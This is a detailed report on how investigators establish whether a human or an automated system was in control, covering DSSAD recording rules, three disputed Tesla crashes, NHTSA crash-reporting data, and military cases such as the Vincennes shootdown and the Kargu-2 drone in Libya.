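Germany required vehicles to record changes of control before the UN did. Since 2017, section 63a of its Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with highly or fully automated driving functions to store the time and position, obtained by satellite navigation, whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system has a technical fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident.

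Regulation 157 does not require the recorder to store the car's position, which can be more useful than the time. At the roadworks, the system switched off eight metres before the car reached the worker. A position accurate to five metres would have shown that the driver had control at impact, which the time stamp could not show. This would work only if the receiver updated its position several times a second, because the car was travelling at 20 metres a second.

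China's mandatory standard for these recorders, GB 44497-2024, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to vehicles with automated driving systems and requires entries for mode changes and longer stretches of data around collisions. This makes it closer to Regulation 185 than to the German law, which concentrates on handovers and faults. China is also preparing a broader national regulation on automated driving. Its delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation would build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions.

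In countries without a binding rule, manufacturers can follow voluntary standards. SAE J3197, first published in 2020, defines data elements and a common format for a logger that stores data when a trigger occurs. On its own, such a logger is closer to a crash recorder with extra information about the automated system than to a full history of handovers. IEEE 1616.1, from 2023, is a standard for the DSSAD. Investigators can better interpret a car's data if they know its maker followed either standard, but neither requires a company to fit a recorder or hand over its contents.

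### The dispute over how much to record

CLEPA, which represents European car-parts suppliers, questions whether the amount of data required by the new rules is proportionate in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026). It warns that storing non-essential data would raise cloud costs, complicate vehicle design and make compliance harder.

American manufacturers have related concerns. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) supported adoption of the global technical regulation but told NHTSA that the regulation could put personal privacy and confidential business information at risk. It also objected to reporting the same crashes twice, since companies already report them under a US order.

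The cost argument is much stronger for images than for the mode history. If each mode entry takes 100 bytes, the 2,500 entries in the footnote to Regulation 157 would need 250 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Fourteen seconds of images from one camera, at ten 200-kilobyte images a second, would need 28 megabytes for a single event, more than a hundred times as much. Regulators could therefore require a longer mode history, or times recorded to a tenth of a second, with little extra storage, even if they accepted the suppliers' objection to images.

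Protecting privacy can make an investigation harder. A list of handovers shows when somebody was travelling, and adding positions shows where. Regulation 157 leaves access to the data to national law and allows countries to remove dates and times from the mode data retrieved with a crash record. Without dates and times, an investigator cannot easily match the record to street camera footage. If the alleged offence was running a red light, there may be no crash trigger from which to measure the time. One solution would be to keep the times in the vehicle but release them only by court order.

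European authorities have generally pressed for more detail. In February 2026, the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly proposed changes to the rules on detected objects and data precision, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026). Their case is partly about legal responsibility. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, says the record can establish that the system was in control, and therefore who is legally liable. The continuous data would then help regulators reconstruct what happened and compare it with how the system should have behaved.

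The Commission also wanted a trigger that would not depend on an impact. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists the Commission's November 2025 proposal for one based on "time to collision", alongside a position paper and amendments from the carmakers' and suppliers' associations. Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres from a barrier and approaching it at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. Such a trigger could have started a recording at the roadworks even though the impact was too light to detect. It would also fire in many near misses, adding to the data that the suppliers consider excessive.

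In the United States, the consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) asked that reports to regulators state whether the system had requested a takeover, had started to bring the vehicle to a safe stop or had left its approved conditions. It also wanted them to mention any remote assistance or operation. A company can report this reliably only if the vehicle or a control centre has recorded it, so the request is partly a case for a fuller mode record.

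### Driver assistance

None of these UN rules requires a DSSAD for Level 2 driver assistance. CTV News notes that the 2026 rules exclude assisted systems. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers them, has sections on monitoring by the manufacturer and on information about the system, but none on a DSSAD. The omission makes legal sense because the driver stays responsible throughout, so there is no transfer of responsibility to record. Investigators may still need to know whether the driver or the system was steering, especially if they suspect a defect.

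The regulation's definition of a safety-critical event is a poor substitute for a mode record. It covers collisions that happen while the system is in "on" mode and either cause an injury needing medical assistance or set off an airbag or similar device. But "on" includes a stand-by state in which the system produces no control output, so a crash can qualify even though the driver was doing all the steering and braking. A crash falls outside the definition if the driver switches the system off completely half a second before impact, although the system may have steered the car into danger. An investigator would need the times of the changes between "active", "stand-by" and "off", which the definition does not supply.

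CLEPA also wants clarity on the boundary between automated driving and driver assistance. The boundary affects what evidence is available, because two cars might steer themselves along a motorway in much the same way, but only the one approved as automated would have to record who was driving.

### When a deactivation is complete

The recorder can timestamp a deactivation only if the rules define when one begins and ends. In October 2026, experts met in Sydney to plan further work on the new UN rules, and Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed several clarifications, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises.

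The existing text does not clearly define when a system-initiated deactivation begins. Under one proposal, an early notice telling the user to prepare would not count as the start. If a car displayed such a notice at 09:00:00 and began the handover at 09:00:20, a recorder that treated the notice as the start would make the driver appear twenty seconds slower to respond than she was.

Under another proposal, the system would keep the vehicle under safe control until deactivation was complete, gradually reducing its own steering and braking as the driver took over and increasing them again if the vehicle responded unsafely. This may well be safer than switching off at once, but the driver and the system would share control for a short time, perhaps a second or two. A single "deactivated" entry could not show how much each contributed, so an investigator would need to know when the transfer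 started and ended, and the system's share of control in between.

A deactivation might also never finish. If the user was not suitably engaged when the time for the handover ran out, the system would have to cancel the deactivation and fall back to a safer state. If the user had asked for the deactivation, the system could instead resume driving as before. It would have to tell the user promptly that it had cancelled, and why. If a recorder stored the user's request but not the cancellation, its record would wrongly indicate that the user was driving from then on.

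The group also wants to redefine "suitably engaged". Instead of touching the steering wheel, the user would have to be physically in position to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover. Under this definition, the system might have stayed in control for longer at the roadworks. An investigator would need to know which version of the rules the car's software followed before interpreting the recorded entries.

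The United Kingdom pointed out that the new rules do not provide for recording remote termination, which lets someone outside the vehicle disable its automated features until they withdraw the instruction. The record might therefore show that a feature became unavailable but not that a person had disabled it remotely. The British delegation also asked what the recorder should store after a vehicle has left the conditions for which its system was designed, and offered three answers. The experts have yet to settle these questions, and their plan for the second phase of work runs to 2028.

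## Road crashes in which the mode was disputed

The UN rules on DSSADs leave out driver assistance, and no US federal rule requires carmakers to record its use. The three crashes below all happened in the United States and involved Teslas with Level 2 assistance. Investigators had to work out the mode from crash recorders, tests with similar cars and data that Tesla had collected for its own purposes.

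### Spring, Texas: the empty driver's seat

At about 9:07 p.m. on 17 April 2021, a Tesla Model S left a residential road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. The 59-year-old owner and his 69-year-old passenger died. First responders found one man in the front passenger seat and the other in the back, according to CBS News. Claims Journal (2021) reports that police said witness statements also suggested nobody had been in the driver's seat. The Dallas Express quotes a county constable as saying that, on preliminary findings, "there was no one at the wheel of that vehicle". These accounts raised the possibility that Autopilot had been driving.

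Autopilot combined Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Ten days after the crash, Tesla said on its quarterly earnings call that Autosteer "did not and could not engage" on that road, according to Claims Journal's *Automated Steering ‘Not Available’ on Texas Road Where Tesla Crashed* (2021).

Some of the earliest evidence against the empty-seat theory came from the owner's home security cameras, which showed him getting into the driver's seat and his passenger into the front passenger seat, according to a May statement by the NTSB (2021). The car then accelerated out of view and left the road after about 550 feet. Even at an average of 30 mph, that drive would have lasted only 12 or 13 seconds, leaving very little time for a driver to climb into the back.

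The fire had destroyed the car's data storage device and any mode history on it. It had also damaged the restraint control module, which can record speed, seat belt use and airbag deployment. The NTSB's laboratory repaired the module's recorder and read it with the manufacturer's help, according to an NTSB passage reproduced in thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Tesla crash texas driver seat occupied ntsb* (2021). The data showed that both front seats were occupied with belts fastened, and that the accelerator was pressed as far as 98.8 percent. The NTSB (2021) added in an October statement that an impact had damaged the steering wheel.

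These findings showed that a driver was in the seat, but not which mode the car was in, because a driver can sit there with Autopilot on. The evidence on the mode came from tests of a similar car on the same road, which the NTSB had already reported in May. In those tests, cruise control would engage, but Autosteer would not, because the road had no lane lines. According to the final report, as quoted in IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Not at Fault in Fatal Crash, Safety Probe Finds*, the car accelerated from 39 to 67 mph in the last five seconds. Cruise control could not have been engaged at those speeds on that road.

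The NTSB's *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, published in February 2023, gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. According to Fortune (2023), the NTSB concluded that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash.

The NTSB established the mode without any record of it, mainly by showing that the alternatives were impossible. This assumes that the test car behaved like the burnt one. Different software, or a hidden setting like the one that suppressed Autopilot's prompts, could in principle have made the two cars differ, and the fire had destroyed much of the evidence needed to check. But the pedal data came from a separate recorder and also pointed to a human driver, so the conclusion that the owner was driving is very strong. The police had inferred where the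 driver was before the crash from where a body was found afterwards, which was much weaker evidence than it looked.

### Key Largo, Florida: the missing snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home in a Model S near Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe at about 60 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. *Paint It Black* (Kushner, 2026) reports that McGee told the police he had been using "cruise control", by which he meant Autopilot.

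Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon settled with McGee and sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*. They argued that the company should not have let drivers use Autopilot on such a road. Tesla blamed McGee alone. To decide between them, a jury would want to know what Autopilot had detected and controlled in the last few seconds before the crash. For five years the plaintiffs could not get the data that would show this.

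Drawing on court records, Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that right after the crash, the car packed video and other data into a single file, called a collision snapshot, and sent it to Tesla. Tesla's servers confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion. Teslas did this routinely after such crashes, so the marking is not in itself evidence that anyone wanted to hide the file.

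David Riso, who investigated the crash for the Florida Highway Patrol, asked a Tesla lawyer for the data. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, a strongly critical account based on the trial transcripts, reports his testimony that the lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena, suggested he write a letter instead, and told him what to put in it. Riso received records from the car's entertainment system and a video from one camera, but not the full snapshot, which he could hardly have known existed.

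In June 2019, Riso took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data were corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched the computer on. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the plaintiffs, said that switching the computer on starts automatic processes, including software updates, which could have overwritten the snapshot.

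The computer then stayed in police storage until 2024, when the plaintiffs recovered it. They hired "Green", the hacker who had earlier reported Autopilot's hidden mode. Tesla proposed switching the computer on to see what it contained. Green refused, and under a court order the experts instead copied its memory chip bit by bit. Jason Lewis, a forensic consultant, supervised the work and made four copies so each party had one. Within minutes of opening a copy, Green found key data marked for deletion and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

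The recovered data also included the file's name, its location on Tesla's servers and its hash, according to Electrek, so the plaintiffs could now demand that specific file. Tesla produced it in May 2025, with access logs showing that the company had held it since 18:16 Pacific time on the day of the crash (21:16 in Florida), two minutes after the crash time in the court documents. An examiner could use the hash to check whether Tesla's file was the one the car had sent.

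### What the recovered data showed about Autopilot

Electrek reports that the data showed Autopilot was active, Autosteer was steering, and McGee neither braked nor turned the wheel. The car's map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, but the system stayed on.

McGee was controlling the speed, however. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 mph in a 45 mph zone, and Tesla argued that this overrode the cruise control. The effective mode was therefore mixed, because the system was steering while the driver set the speed. "Autopilot was on" and "the driver had overridden Autopilot" would each be accurate but incomplete.

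Tesla also argued that pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking, a separate safety function. But according to Kushner, Tesla's representative testified that in 2019 this function would not have operated in a collision at a T-junction anyway. If both statements are correct, pressing the accelerator is not enough to explain why the car failed to brake.

A reconstruction from the data showed that the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, it would have reached them about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds after detecting each one. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it proved that the car had failed to warn him. Both claims could be true, because an attentive driver might have seen the end of the road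 well before the system reacted to the truck.

Published accounts still disagree about the final moments. Kushner writes that Autopilot gave up control in the last seconds and displayed a prompt to take over immediately, and that the car issued its last alert 1.65 seconds before impact. Electrek reports that the data contained no such takeover alert. The disagreement also affects the question of mode, because if Autopilot had given up control, nobody was steering the car when it hit the Tahoe. Outsiders would need the log and an explanation of its entries to decide which account is right.

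The log of past warnings can also help check whether the record of a journey is complete. According to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times in three months because he ignored its warnings, including once on the journey that ended in the crash. A lockout lasted until the driver put the car in park and then back into drive. A complete record of that journey should therefore show the car in park between the lockout and the next use of Autopilot.

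### Tesla's explanation, the verdict and the appeal

Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding the snapshot, because it helped the company's case. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," he said. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers said too much had happened for it to be unintentional.

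The manager of the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had most likely deleted the server's copy, probably as part of a large batch of files. This is hard to reconcile with Electrek's report that Tesla produced the original file in 2025. A second copy may have survived, or the manager may have testified before anyone found the file.

The judge, Beth Bloom, did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla's initial failure to produce the data was intentional, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of retrieving it. Her finding seems fair on the published evidence. Tesla's false statements about the data are well documented, but a large company can make such statements because the people answering have not searched properly.

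On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 33 percent of the fault to Tesla and 67 percent to McGee. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The verdict rested on more than the mode, since the jury also heard that Autopilot monitored drivers poorly, that Tesla let them use it on unsuitable roads and that its marketing encouraged too much trust. A person familiar with the case told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data probably had a significant effect on the verdict, though nobody can measure that effect.

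Tesla appealed the verdict to the federal Eleventh Circuit appeals court. In September 2026, the plaintiffs argued that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Curley reported that Tesla was urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending at that time.

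### Katy, Texas: overridden or disabled

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 drove straight across a T-junction in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. According to The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says*, her family said the driver, Michael Butler, had told police that he had engaged Autopilot. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports another version, in which he told police that he had passed out while using the system. The car had Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, which can also obey traffic signals and change lanes.

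Before the end of June, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, posted that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%". The NTSB agreed in its preliminary report of 15 July. It said that the driver had engaged the system and then overridden it with full accelerator before the crash, and that the car was travelling at more than 70 mph on a road with a 30 mph limit.

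Some press reports replaced "overrode" with "disabled". But an override does not necessarily switch the system off, so it may still have been steering, as Autosteer was in Key Largo. The NTSB's report does not say who or what was steering in Katy, so the headline of *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room* (Condon, 2026) goes further than the report in saying the car was "being steered by a human".

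Whether Butler or the system was steering matters because the road ended at the junction and traffic had to turn right. If Butler was steering, he failed to turn. If the system was, investigators would have to establish whether it detected the end of the road, whether it tried to turn, and whether any car could have made that turn at over 70 mph. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal “Autopilot” Crash* notes that in Key Largo the car detected that it was leaving drivable space and carried on, and suggests the same problem may have recurred. The published data neither support nor exclude this.

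The accelerator reading doesn't fully rule out Butler's account either. It shows how far the pedal moved but not whether he pressed it deliberately, and a person who has lost consciousness could conceivably leave a foot on it. Investigators found searches on his phone such as "Tesla FSD too timid", which suggest that he wanted the car to drive faster. That makes a deliberate press more plausible, but the searches are weak evidence of what he did that evening. Medical evidence and any footage of the driver would be more useful.

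Prosecutors have charged Butler with manslaughter, and Avila's family has sued both him and Tesla. The Next Web writes that the NTSB's finding clears Tesla's software in this crash, but the NTSB says that its information is preliminary, that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation, and that it has not yet determined the probable cause. So far it has established that the system was the selected mode and that the driver's pedal input overrode its control of speed.

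### Who held the data

The three investigations differed in how much they depended on Tesla.

| Crash | Where the main evidence was | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | The burnt crash recorder, home cameras and the road itself | The NTSB, with help from the recorder module's manufacturer |
| Key Largo | The Autopilot computer and Tesla's servers | Tesla from the first evening; outside experts only after five years |
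| Katy | The car's electronic data | Tesla within days; the NTSB reported the data a month later without saying who decoded them |

In the crash in Spring, Texas, Tesla's statement about Autosteer was right, and the NTSB could confirm it by testing a similar car on the same road. Tesla's statement about the Katy crash also agreed with the NTSB's findings. But Tesla is a party to that investigation, and if the NTSB relied on Tesla to decode the data, the agreement is weaker independent confirmation. In the Key Largo crash, Tesla's statements about its data were wrong, and outsiders could prove this only because the police had kept the computer.

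Philip Koopman, an engineer who was not involved in the Key Largo case, describes two copies of a Tesla's data in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025). After a crash, the car sends operating data to Tesla, including whether Autopilot was on and whether the driver steered or braked. A small memory card behind the dashboard holds a fuller set, which can go back to the car's purchase. The card's format is proprietary, so reading it is slow, but Koopman says an outsider can do it.

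The second copy is easy to lose, because an insurer may write the car off and sell it for parts before anyone asks about the mode. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on such crashes, advises owners to ask the insurer to hold the car until somebody has established what happened. Koopman adds that nobody should touch the computer, and that the owner should secure a documented chain of custody for the card. The owner may not want to do any of this if the data might show that the accident was his fault, so an injured third party may need a court order.

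Access to crash data may also be getting harder. Green told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening its controls, and that he could not extract the data if a crash like the one in Key Largo happened today. If he is right, the maker's copy will often be the only readable one. Tighter security also protects the data from thieves and forgers, so the remedy is probably to require a format and procedure that courts and investigators can use, as the UN rules do for automated vehicles.

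Data can be missing even when the maker hasn't deleted them. In a lawsuit over a 2021 Autopilot crash near Houston, the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged in a court filing that Tesla had probably deleted the data. They later told Kushner's publisher that they had learned during discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, that Tesla had not deleted them.

### Why the US order looks back 30 seconds

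Regulators also need to know how often crashes involve driver assistance across a whole fleet. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 assistance was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

Because of the window, a crash still counts if the mode changes shortly before impact. If the order had covered only systems that were on at impact, Tesla could truthfully have left out many crashes like the sixteen in NHTSA's 2022 report, in which Autopilot stopped controlling the car just before impact.

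Such timing alone doesn't show that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame. A system that can no longer find a safe path will tend to switch off when a collision is close, whatever its designers intended. To show intent, an investigator would need the rules in the software or the company's internal documents. With a 30-second reporting window, switching off one second before a crash would not keep it out of the reports.

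The 30-second window also includes crashes in which the driver had clearly taken over. A car travelling at 60 mph covers half a mile in that time, so the manufacturer may have to report a crash even if the driver switched the system off half a mile before hitting a wall. The order's figures therefore count crashes that followed recent use of the system, and they shouldn't be quoted as counts of crashes that the system caused, or even of crashes in which it was in control.

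To find out what happened within the window, somebody has to examine each crash. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed a long investigation of Tesla, covers 956 crashes. The agency set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was unrelated for some other reason. It sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

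| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
| The car left the road in low traction, for example in the wet | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver's inputs inadvertently switched Autosteer off | 111 |

In the last group, almost a quarter of the 467 crashes, the driver had unintentionally switched off Autopilot's steering, perhaps by nudging the wheel. The driver could then honestly tell the police that Autopilot was steering, while the car's log correctly showed that it was not. If the two conflict, an investigator should therefore not assume that the driver is lying or that the log is wrong.

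### How uneven data distort the counts

NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, some for lack of data and others because Autopilot was off, but its summary does not give the number in each group. This makes a crash rate hard to calculate, because the crashes that lacked data might belong in the count and the true number of relevant crashes could be well above 467.

Manufacturers can report only the crashes they learn about. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. The first maker learns of 90 because its cars send a message when an airbag deploys. The second maker's cars send no such message, so it learns of only 15, from lawsuits and customer complaints. The first maker appears to have six times as many crashes as the second. A maker could improve its apparent record by collecting less data.

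The NTSB investigated two fatal 2024 crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-Es, one in San Antonio and one in Philadelphia. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode, and neither the drivers nor the system braked or steered before impact. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026) reports that the data Ford's cars send to the company do not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment, and that manufacturers were slow to learn of crashes involving partial automation. Manufacturers also differed in how many incidents they reported and where they got their information. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's data are probably incomplete.

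The San Antonio crash also shows how a mode history can end too early. One set of data that the car transmitted recorded its changes of driving mode but ended about five and a half minutes before the crash. That set alone could not have shown whether BlueCruise was on at impact, or at any point in the 30 seconds that the order covers, so the NTSB had to use other data to establish the mode. The agency warned that without a federal recording requirement, critical information remains inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and even the carmakers.

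Even a manufacturer that collects a lot of data may miscount crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes in which Full Self-Driving was engaged. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) says this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period under investigation. Better labelling would then increase the number of reported crashes even if the cars had become no more dangerous.

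## Military incidents and recovered weapons

American courts can order a carmaker to hand over its data, but armed forces mostly investigate their own shootdowns and decide what to publish. If the accused force belongs to another country, outsiders may get no records and have to work from wreckage, intercepted messages and how the weapons behaved.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, from the US command responsible for the region, led the investigation. His report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1988), relies heavily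 on magnetic tapes from the ship's computers. A naval laboratory in Virginia signed for the tapes three days after the shootdown and copied almost everything on them.

The tapes are good evidence of the control mode because they recorded many of the crew's button presses. In the last two minutes, one operator pressed the button to request a guidance radar more than twenty times without success, because the officer coordinating air defence had not completed his part of the procedure. That officer pressed the wrong button five times when the system prompted him to select a weapon. Somebody turned the firing key at 06:54:05 UTC, and the report attributes this to the captain, William Rogers. The air defence officer found the right button three seconds later, the operator authorised firing at 06:54:19, and the first missile left the ship at 06:54:22. An automatic engagement would have needed none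 of these steps, so the effective mode was direct command.

Nobody could extract data from the display system, so investigators could not determine what the captain, his main air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer had done at their consoles. They had to rely on testimony for what the three men had looked at.

According to the report, one of the ship's close-in guns, a last defence against missiles, was in an automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. The gun played no part in the shootdown. But an investigator who knew only that it was set to "auto" could have concluded that it was free to fire by itself, when the "hold fire" setting prevented this.

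The crew's memories differed sharply from the tapes.

| | Recorded by the ship's system | Remembered by some of the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, between 6,000 and 8,000 feet around launch |
| Speed | About 385 knots at launch | 445 to 450 knots |
| Identification code | One code, of a type that civil and military aircraft both use | Also a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |

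Later that day, the crew of the Vincennes sent headquarters their own account, which put the aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending, with a speed of 445 knots and the F-14's code. An outsider with only this message would have had a prompt, detailed and official description of the aircraft that was wrong on all three points.

Investigators could explain some of the errors. The airliner did pass through about 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the first missile hit it. The military code may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because the operator who read it had left his equipment pointing at the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner took off. The main system did not always match readings from that equipment to a particular aircraft, so the code's absence from the tapes does not show that he imagined it.

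The reports that the airliner was descending are harder to explain. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led a crew member to distort what he saw to fit an attack he already expected. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* offers a simpler explanation. The system had changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he received accurate information about the jet, which was descending at 450 knots, rather than about the airliner.

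The 1988 timeline partly supports this explanation. About two minutes before the shootdown, an operator briefly selected track 4474, which by then was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. The investigators had ruled out a mix-up of track numbers, but their reasoning covered only track 4131. They could have had the evidence for this explanation without recognising it.

Fogarty's conclusion that no American was negligent deserves some caution, since he was judging his own side and did not have the airliner's flight recorder. His technical findings are much more credible, partly because they contradict the crew's account. Sailors on another American ship, USS Sides, had also seen the aircraft climbing, and the British ship HMS Beaver supplied its own recordings of the radio warnings.

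### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March it hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, and on 2 April it hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, according to The Register (2004).

Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 report for CNAS, a Washington think tank, by a psychologist with long experience of the system. The published findings don't clearly establish which mode was in use in either shootdown.

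The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, wrote that the Patriot air-defence system's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that operators had learned in training to trust the software. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles amid some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft after classifying one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar.

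"Largely automatic" describes how Patriot units generally operated, not the setting on a particular console. A crew in semi-automatic mode who accept every recommendation may produce the same result as a battery in automatic mode, but the control mode would still differ because the crew gave the command to fire. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, which would make sense in either mode.

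Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that an Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually rather than on automatic. This suggests that units had used automatic mode, or at least that the Army was worried about it, but does not show that either battery was in that mode when it fired. The briefing also urged commanders to avoid "autonomous fire units", which in air defence usually means batteries that have lost contact with their headquarters. Such a battery may well have a person at the controls.

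The British account suggests that humans were involved in the Tornado shootdown. According to The Register, the Ministry of Defence blamed a "system error" linked to the aircraft's identification equipment and described inexperienced US troops who relied heavily on technology to make decisions. This implies that the troops had a decision to make, but that is an inference from a summary, and weaker evidence than the recorded button presses from Vincennes.

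Although the board heard from Army and Air Force investigators and from Raytheon, which makes Patriot, it found that there was often "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The modes Patriot was in during the two mistaken engagements are not public, though the board's full report, which is classified, may identify them. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory separately studied human performance in the two incidents, which it put at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements. This agrees with the board's figures of two aircraft and nine missiles, or eleven engagements in total.

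### The Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that can circle over an area before attacking. In the Libyan civil war, Turkey supported the government in Tripoli against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. A UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo reported in March 2021 that drones had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. Many people have since cited this passage as the first reported use of an autonomous weapon against humans.

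The wording of the panel's report, United Nations (2021), is less definite. It attributes the attacks to remotely piloted combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and to similar munitions, without saying which carried out which attack. It then says that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. A weapon that doesn't require a connection may still have one that its operator uses. The passage gives no date, place or casualties for any particular attack by Kargu-2. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) therefore treats the passage as describing a "possible use", and notes that it doesn't say for certain that such weapons killed anyone.

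The sources are hard for outsiders to check. One footnote covers the panel's whole discussion of how weapons had changed the war. It lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but does not link any of them to the sentence about programming. The panel says it identified the Kargu-2 transfer on 27 May 2020, two months after the Tripoli government announced its offensive. An annex contains an infographic about the drone. This material may be adequate evidence that the drone reached Libya, which was the main question for a panel on an arms embargo, but establishing its mode in an attack requires different evidence.

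The panel also reported that the supplier, Turkey, had not answered its questions about arms supplies in detail, if at all. It said the same of Jordan and the United Arab Emirates.

The Turkish denials do not settle the matter either. Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way but acknowledged that Turkish platforms could field the technology, according to Kallenborn. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports a broader denial from the manufacturer, STM, about what the drone can do. Yet STM had said that the Kargu used machine learning to select and engage targets and could operate in groups of 20, according to The Independent. A company may exaggerate in its advertising or play down a capability after bad publicity, so neither of STM's statements is reliable evidence of what happened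 in Libya.

The mode therefore remains unproven. The panel's description could be right if its confidential sources included an operator or a technician who had set up the drones, but outsiders cannot check this. Altmann, who wants to ban such weapons, says only that early models "may have been used" in Libya, and in Ukraine in 2023.

### What wreckage can show

Kallenborn proposes that arms controllers focus on how weapons behave in combat and on what is left of them. Inspectors may find no scarce materials or specialised factory behind a simple autonomous weapon, since hobbyists have built paintball guns that pick their own targets. Wreckage, by contrast, is plentiful. Ukraine and Russia have produced millions of drones because they lose so many. Organisations such as Conflict Armament Research already identify weapon components and trace where they came from.

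The evidence he suggests collecting varies in what it can prove:

| Evidence | What it mainly shows | What could mislead an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Flight log, images and video | Use, if the log records the mode or the operator's commands | The log may omit mode changes |
| No means of receiving commands | Use without human control after launch | A person may have chosen the target before launch |
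| A working command link | Capability for human control | The link may have been idle or jammed |
| An AI chip | Capability for automation | The chip may only help the drone follow a target that a person chose |
| No AI chip | Probably no capability to recognise targets | Simpler sensors can find some targets |
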